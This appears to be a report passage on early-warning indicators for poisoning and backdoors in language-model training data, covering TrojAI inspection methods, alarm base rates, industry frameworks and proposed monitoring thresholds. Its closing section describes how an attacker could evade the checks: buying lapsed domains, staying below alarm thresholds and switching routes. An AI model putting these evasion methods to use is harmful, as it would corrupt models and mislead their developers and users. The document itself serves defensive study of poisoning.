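A leading indicator changes before the event people want to prevent, and a lagging indicator changes after it. The same check can be either, depending on the event. Suppose a poisoner buys a lapsed domain in March and changes its pages in April. The crawler copies the pages in June, training runs from September to December, and the poisoner first uses the trigger a year later. The developer could spot the new owner in ownership records in March, before any page has changed, or spot the changed pages in June by comparing the crawl with an earlier one. Inspecting the finished model could not reveal the backdoor until December, before it harms anyone but after the developer has paid for the training run. Inspection is therefore a leading indicator if the event to prevent is that harm. For decisions about data, the event to prevent is training on poisoned documents,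 so inspection is a lagging indicator.

IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, began studying this kind of inspection in 2020 through its TrojAI programme. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes two main methods. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's parameters without running the model. It is fast and works best on small models when the inspector has a reference set for comparison. In large models, the traces of a backdoor become too faint. Trigger inversion works backwards to find the input that activates the backdoor. It was arguably the most successful method in the programme's competitions, but it needs far more computing power.

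Both methods fail on large language models, according to Reese and colleagues, because there are too many possible inputs to search and a trigger can be an abstract idea or the course of a conversation. Inspectors also face false alarms. Models learn shortcuts from ordinary data, such as associating cows with grass, and an attacker can exploit some of these just like a planted trigger. An inspector who finds a shortcut may not be able to tell whether someone planted it.

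Even a correct alarm at this stage leaves the developer with a backdoor that nobody knows how to remove completely without damaging the model. A warning in June would have let the developer delete ten web pages instead. TrojAI concentrated on finished models because many organisations get their models from someone else and never see the training data. For them, inspecting the model is the earliest check available. The programme did not cover searching for poisoned data within a corpus.

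### Why most alarms are false

Poisoning is rare, so most of the sources that even a fairly accurate alarm flags will be clean. Suppose a developer has 10,000 sources and someone has tampered with 5 of them. An alarm that catches 80% of the tampered sources and wrongly flags 2% of the clean ones will flag 4 tampered sources and about 200 clean ones.

| | Tampered | Clean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
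| Alarm | 4 | 200 | 204 |
| No alarm | 1 | 9,795 | 9,796 |
| Total | 5 | 9,995 | 10,000 |

Only 4 of the 204 alarms are real, or about 2%. The general formula is:

share of alarms that are real = (p × c) ÷ (p × c + (1 − p) × f)

Here p is the share of sources that someone has tampered with (0.0005), c is the share of those that the alarm catches (0.8), and f is the share of clean sources that it flags (0.02).

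The alarm is still useful because one in 51 flagged sources is bad, compared with one in 2,000 overall. If a person needs half an hour to check each source, checking the flagged ones takes about 100 hours, rather than 5,000 hours for all 10,000.

Cutting false alarms helps much more than catching more attacks. If the alarm caught all five tampered sources, 2.4% of alarms would be real. If it still caught four but flagged only 0.2% of the clean sources, 17% would be real.

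The total number of alarms is almost useless as a warning of tampering. Without tampering, the developer would expect 200 alarms instead of 204, and chance typically moves the count by about 14 in either direction. The developer therefore has to examine the flagged sources one by one, and can't assume that a month with few alarms was free of tampering.

False alarms are an even bigger problem in the example corpus. If 25 of its 600,000 websites are hostile, enough to supply 250 poisoned documents, the same alarm would flag 20 of them along with about 12,000 clean sites, so only about one flagged site in 600 would be hostile.

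A second signal can help a great deal if it is independent of the first, meaning that a source that triggers the first is no more likely than any other source of its kind to trigger the second. The table uses the same 10,000 sources and assumes both signals have the same accuracy as before.

| When the developer investigates | Tampered sources flagged | Clean sources flagged | Alarms that are real |
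|---|---|---|---|
| One signal goes off | 4 | 200 | 2% |
| Both go off, and they are independent | 3.2 | 4 | 44% |
| Either goes off, and they are independent | 4.8 | 396 | 1.2% |
| Both go off, but half of the clean sources that set off one also set off the other | 3.2 | 100 | 3% |

Requiring both signals raises the share of alarms that are real from 2% to 44%, but also misses more attacks. Most of the gain disappears if the signals often go off together for harmless reasons, which is common. For example, when a small business sells its website, the new owner may redesign the pages and move them to new addresses. The ownership record, content and provenance then all change at once, although nothing is wrong.

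Several signals can also miss an attack for the same reason. If someone who has owned a website for years puts poison on new pages, checks for changes in ownership and checks for edits to existing pages will both miss it. Two signals work best together when their false alarms have different causes. For example, the sale of a website has little to do with a sudden rise in articles about a rare disease.

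### What organisations use

Financial regulators have a detailed list of indicators for dependence on AI suppliers. It comes from the Financial Stability Board's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025). The Board, which coordinates financial authorities internationally, suggests that they track:

- the number of critical AI services that depend on one provider or on closely connected providers
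- the market shares of the companies that supply models, hardware, computing infrastructure and data
- the number of systemically important institutions whose critical operations rely on outside AI services
- the cost of switching to another provider, and the time it takes

Counting closely connected providers together is sensible, because it avoids the mistake of treating 100 websites with one owner as 100 sources.

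These indicators can move well before a provider fails. The Board cites surveys by the Bank of England and the UK's Financial Conduct Authority in which the top three model providers' share of all the providers that firms named rose from 18% in 2022 to 44% in 2024. The Board sets no thresholds, so a regulator can't tell from its list whether 44% calls for action, though the rise looks like a clear warning.

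Infrequent data collection is another weakness. The Board surveyed its members and received 28 responses from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation. Fewer than half collect monitoring data every year, and none do so more often. The figures can also change for reasons unrelated to risk. Some firms report a purchased model that they have modified as a third-party model, while others report it as their own, so the share of third-party models could change just because firms relabelled models.

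The Financial Stability Board lists data poisoning as one type of cyberattack to count. Such a count is a lagging indicator, and it omits unnoticed backdoors. The number of institutions that use the same pre-trained model or training data is a more useful indicator of poisoning risk. The Board proposes it as a sign that institutions may all make the same trades, but it would also show how many of them a single poisoned dataset could affect.

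Cohere, a company that sells language models to businesses, lists risks by stage in version 1.0 of its Secure AI Frontier Model Framework.

| Stage | Lists data poisoning | Lists supply chain vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Data acquisition and preparation | Yes | Yes |
| Training, evaluation and testing | Yes | No |
| Deployment and maintenance | No | No |
| Improvement and further fine-tuning | No | No |

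The gap at the fine-tuning stage is surprising because Cohere uses user feedback at that stage. In published experiments, fewer than 100 poisoned examples have been enough to plant a backdoor during fine-tuning.

For data acquisition, Cohere promises to record each dataset's source, processing steps, storage location and access permissions, and to apply controls to data vendors and labelling companies. These records could supply figures for several indicators, but the framework doesn't name any metric or threshold for them.

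Cohere's threshold for releasing a new model is that tests show no significant regression from its earlier releases. The chief scientist has the final say, and Cohere investigates and fixes any regressions before release. But this check happens only after training, and ordinary tests are unlikely to reveal a backdoor. If the previous model had the same backdoor, there would be no regression to find.

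Stelling and colleagues carried out their study at SaferAI, an organisation that rates how AI companies manage risk. They graded the published safety frameworks of twelve companies from 0% to 100% on 65 criteria. Overall scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic. Five of the criteria bear directly on whether an indicator can work as an early signal:

| Company | Thresholds in words | Thresholds in numbers | Frequency of testing | Clear risk owners | Pause if safeguards fall short |
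|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 50% | 25% | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| OpenAI | 50% | 25% | 0% | 10% | 50% |
| G42 | 25% | 10% | 50% | 0% | 25% |
| Meta | 50% | 0% | 0% | 10% | 50% |
| Google DeepMind | 25% | 10% | 10% | 0% | 10% |
| Microsoft | 25% | 10% | 75% | 75% | 25% |
| Amazon | 25% | 25% | 0% | 25% | 25% |
| xAI | 25% | 10% | 0% | 25% | 50% |
| NVIDIA | 10% | 0% | 0% | 50% | 25% |
| Magic | 25% | 25% | 50% | 0% | 25% |
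| Naver | 10% | 0% | 90% | 0% | 10% |
| Cohere | 10% | 0% | 0% | 10% | 0% |

Companies score lowest on numerical thresholds, with none above 25%. Many frameworks refer to "meaningful uplift" without defining how much uplift is meaningful. OpenAI came closer by setting its threshold for AI that improves itself at a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. A good grade in one column isn't enough. Naver, for example, promises to test its models every three months, or sooner if their performance rises sixfold, but its thresholds are so vague that the results may not lead to any decision.

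The grades rest on public documents and the judgement of a few researchers, who also helped G42 write its framework. A company gets credit for having a threshold even if the threshold is too high to be useful. Some grades are also out of date. Anthropic's are for a May 2025 policy, and Stelling and colleagues note that the February 2026 version moved away from promises to pause unilaterally.

Most of the indicators in these frameworks measure what a model can do, such as help someone build a weapon. A poisoned model can have the same abilities as a clean one, so a company could get the highest score for its indicators and still have no warning of poisoning.

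### Five signals for data acquisition

The metrics for integrity and diversity suggest five signals that a developer could watch while collecting data.

Integrity coverage falls when a source stops publishing reference digests. If the public hub stopped publishing them for its 1 million documents, coverage of the example corpus would drop from 40% to 30%. This can happen before anyone tampers with a file, so it is a very early warning, but it shows only that tampering would now be harder to notice. Coverage would also fall from 40% to 29% if the crawl grew from 6 million to 10 million pages, so the developer should track coverage separately for each source. Only three of the four sources could publish digests, which keeps false alarms manageable.

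A jump in unexplained changes can reveal tampering before training, as long as the developer compares snapshots in time. In the encyclopedia, 600 articles had changed without review between March and June. If that number normally stays between 500 and 700, another 250 poisoned articles would stand out, but 50 would not. A shortage of moderators could also raise the number, though that isn't entirely a false alarm, because having fewer moderators makes the encyclopedia easier to poison. The signal is close to useless for the open web, where harmless changes affected up to 43% of the images in LAION-400M.

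Ownership changes among source domains are the most promising of the five. An attacker who uses lapsed domains has to buy them first, so the ownership record can change before the pages do. Most buyers are harmless. Suppose 1,000 of the 600,000 websites change hands between two crawls, and a poisoner buys 25 of them. Only one alarm in 40 is real, but the developer can leave out all 1,000 sites without finding out which are poisoned. This removes 10,000 documents, or 0.1% of the corpus. False alarms matter much less when the response removes so little data. The signal misses attackers who don't need to buy a site, such as those who hack one or post comments on it.

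A sudden rise in one source's share of the documents on a topic can reveal an attempt to change a model's answers about that topic. For example, a new uploader who added 1,000 documents about the rare disease would supply two-thirds of all documents on it. An outbreak of the disease could cause a similar rise without any poisoning. A developer who tracks 10,000 topics with a false-alarm rate of 1% would get 100 false alarms at every update. If a poisoner used 100 websites instead of one account, the effective number of sources would jump, so the developer should watch for sharp changes in either direction. Neither kind of change would reveal a rare-trigger backdoor whose documents cover all sorts of subjects.

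Missing provenance is visible as soon as the data arrives, but it is only weakly linked to poisoning. Many legitimate datasets have poor records, and a poisoner can invent good ones. Provenance therefore works better as a condition for accepting data than its absence does as a warning of poisoning. Missing provenance also limits the other signals, because a developer who doesn't know a document's web address can't check who owns the website. A change in a supplier's records may mean more than the overall amount of missing provenance, for example if a vendor that always named its contributors suddenly stops.

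All five still need a threshold, an owner and a response. These are possible choices for the example corpus:

| Signal | Threshold | Owner | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrity coverage | Any fall in a source that used to publish digests | Whoever manages that supplier | Use the last verified copy until the publisher explains |
| Unexplained changes | More than 750 encyclopedia articles between snapshots | Whoever prepares the encyclopedia data | Read the articles, or go back to their older versions |
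| Domain ownership | Any change since the last crawl | The engineer who runs the crawl | Leave the site out for a year |
| One source on one topic | Its share doubles and passes 25% | A specialist in the subject | Read a sample and limit the source's share |
| Missing provenance | Any new dataset without an address or collection date | Whoever approves new datasets | Refuse the dataset until the records arrive |

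Nobody seems to have published how often any of these signals would catch a real attack. A developer could estimate the false-alarm rate from past crawls. To estimate the detection rate, it could have a few employees buy lapsed domains and make harmless changes to the pages without telling the people who watch the signals.

### When the attacker knows the metric

An attacker who knows a threshold can stay below it. If a normal quarter has 600 unexplained changes and the alarm is set at 750, an attacker can alter about 150 encyclopedia articles without triggering it. Another 100 documents could come from ten lapsed domains or from the hub, for a total of 250. A developer should add up the gaps between the normal level and the threshold across all sources and compare the total with the smallest dose known to work.

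A lower threshold reduces the number of changes an attacker can make unnoticed, but it causes more false alarms. If the number of unexplained changes often reaches 700 by chance, an alarm at 650 would go off so often that people would ignore it. In the web crawl, ordinary variation affects many thousands of pages, so no practical threshold on the number of changed pages would stop an attacker who needs only 250.

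The usual argument for a metric that attackers can evade is that evading it takes money or time. How much it takes depends on the rule. Without any check on ownership, 25 lapsed domains cost $250, and the poisoner can change the pages just before the crawl. If the developer excludes every site for a year after a sale, the poisoner has to pay for a second year, which raises the total to $500. The extra $250 would hardly deter anyone, but the year's wait might, because the poisoner would have to plan further ahead without knowing whether the developer will still use the same sources.

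A limit on each topic can achieve more. Suppose the developer caps new sources at 10% of the documents on any topic. The poisoner can then add only 55 documents about the rare disease instead of 1,000, and the 500 legitimate ones outnumber them. But on diabetes, with 20,000 documents, the same limit allows about 2,200 new ones. That is almost nine times the number that reliably planted the gibberish backdoor, so the limit would not stop that kind of attack.

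Attackers can also switch routes. If anyone can upload documents to the hub for free, a strict rule about domains doesn't raise the cost of an attack. The developer should deal with the cheapest route first and move on once another becomes cheaper.

Keeping thresholds secret helps to some extent against data poisoning, because attackers who know a precise threshold know exactly how much they can change without crossing it. But Stelling and colleagues give higher grades to companies that publish precise thresholds, because outsiders can then hold them to account. A developer could publish the list of metrics it watches and show the thresholds only to an auditor.

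Random checks have no threshold that an attacker could stay below. If the developer reads pages from a random 1% of the 600,000 websites, the sample has a 22% chance of including at least one of 25 hostile sites. With 5%, the chance rises to 72%, but someone has to read pages from 30,000 sites. The reader also has to recognise the poison, which is easy if it is gibberish and much harder if it is a well-written article with one false claim.
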